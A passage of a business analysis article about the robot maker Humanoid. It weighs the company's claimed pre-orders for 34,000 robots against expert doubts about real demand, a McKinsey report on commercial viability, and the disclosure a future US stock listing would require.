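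Humanoid also argues in its funding announcement that the market has changed, and that humanoid robots have gone from a research experiment to a technology ready for use. Other robot makers similarly told Fortune that real demand is growing. These companies all sell robots and so have an interest in saying this, but the rapid growth in worldwide shipments partly supports their claims.

Some experts cited by Fortune think demand for robots lags behind the industry's capacity to build them. That would be worrying for Humanoid, although for now it has far more pre-orders than it can fill. Matrix Robotics, which has published a price, had roughly 1,000 orders, about 3% of Humanoid's count. A smaller company might have fewer customers, but customers may also be more careful about how many robots they order when they know what each one costs.

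McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* makes a broader objection, that a wide gap remains between what robots can do in pilots and what is commercially viable at scale. A customer can want 2,000 robots that work as promised and still refuse to buy the ones Humanoid can deliver. The pre-orders may therefore show honest interest in a cheap, reliable robot that doesn't exist yet.

Schaeffler's path from trial to order may not be typical either, since most of the companies on the list presumably don't supply Humanoid or own shares in it.

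Sokolov may eventually have to publish more detail. He told Reuters that Humanoid was considering a US stock-market listing in 2029 or 2030. Investors in a listed company will expect audited revenue and a clear distinction between signed contracts and expressions of interest. The three years he allowed for delivering the 34,000 robots will also have ended by then.
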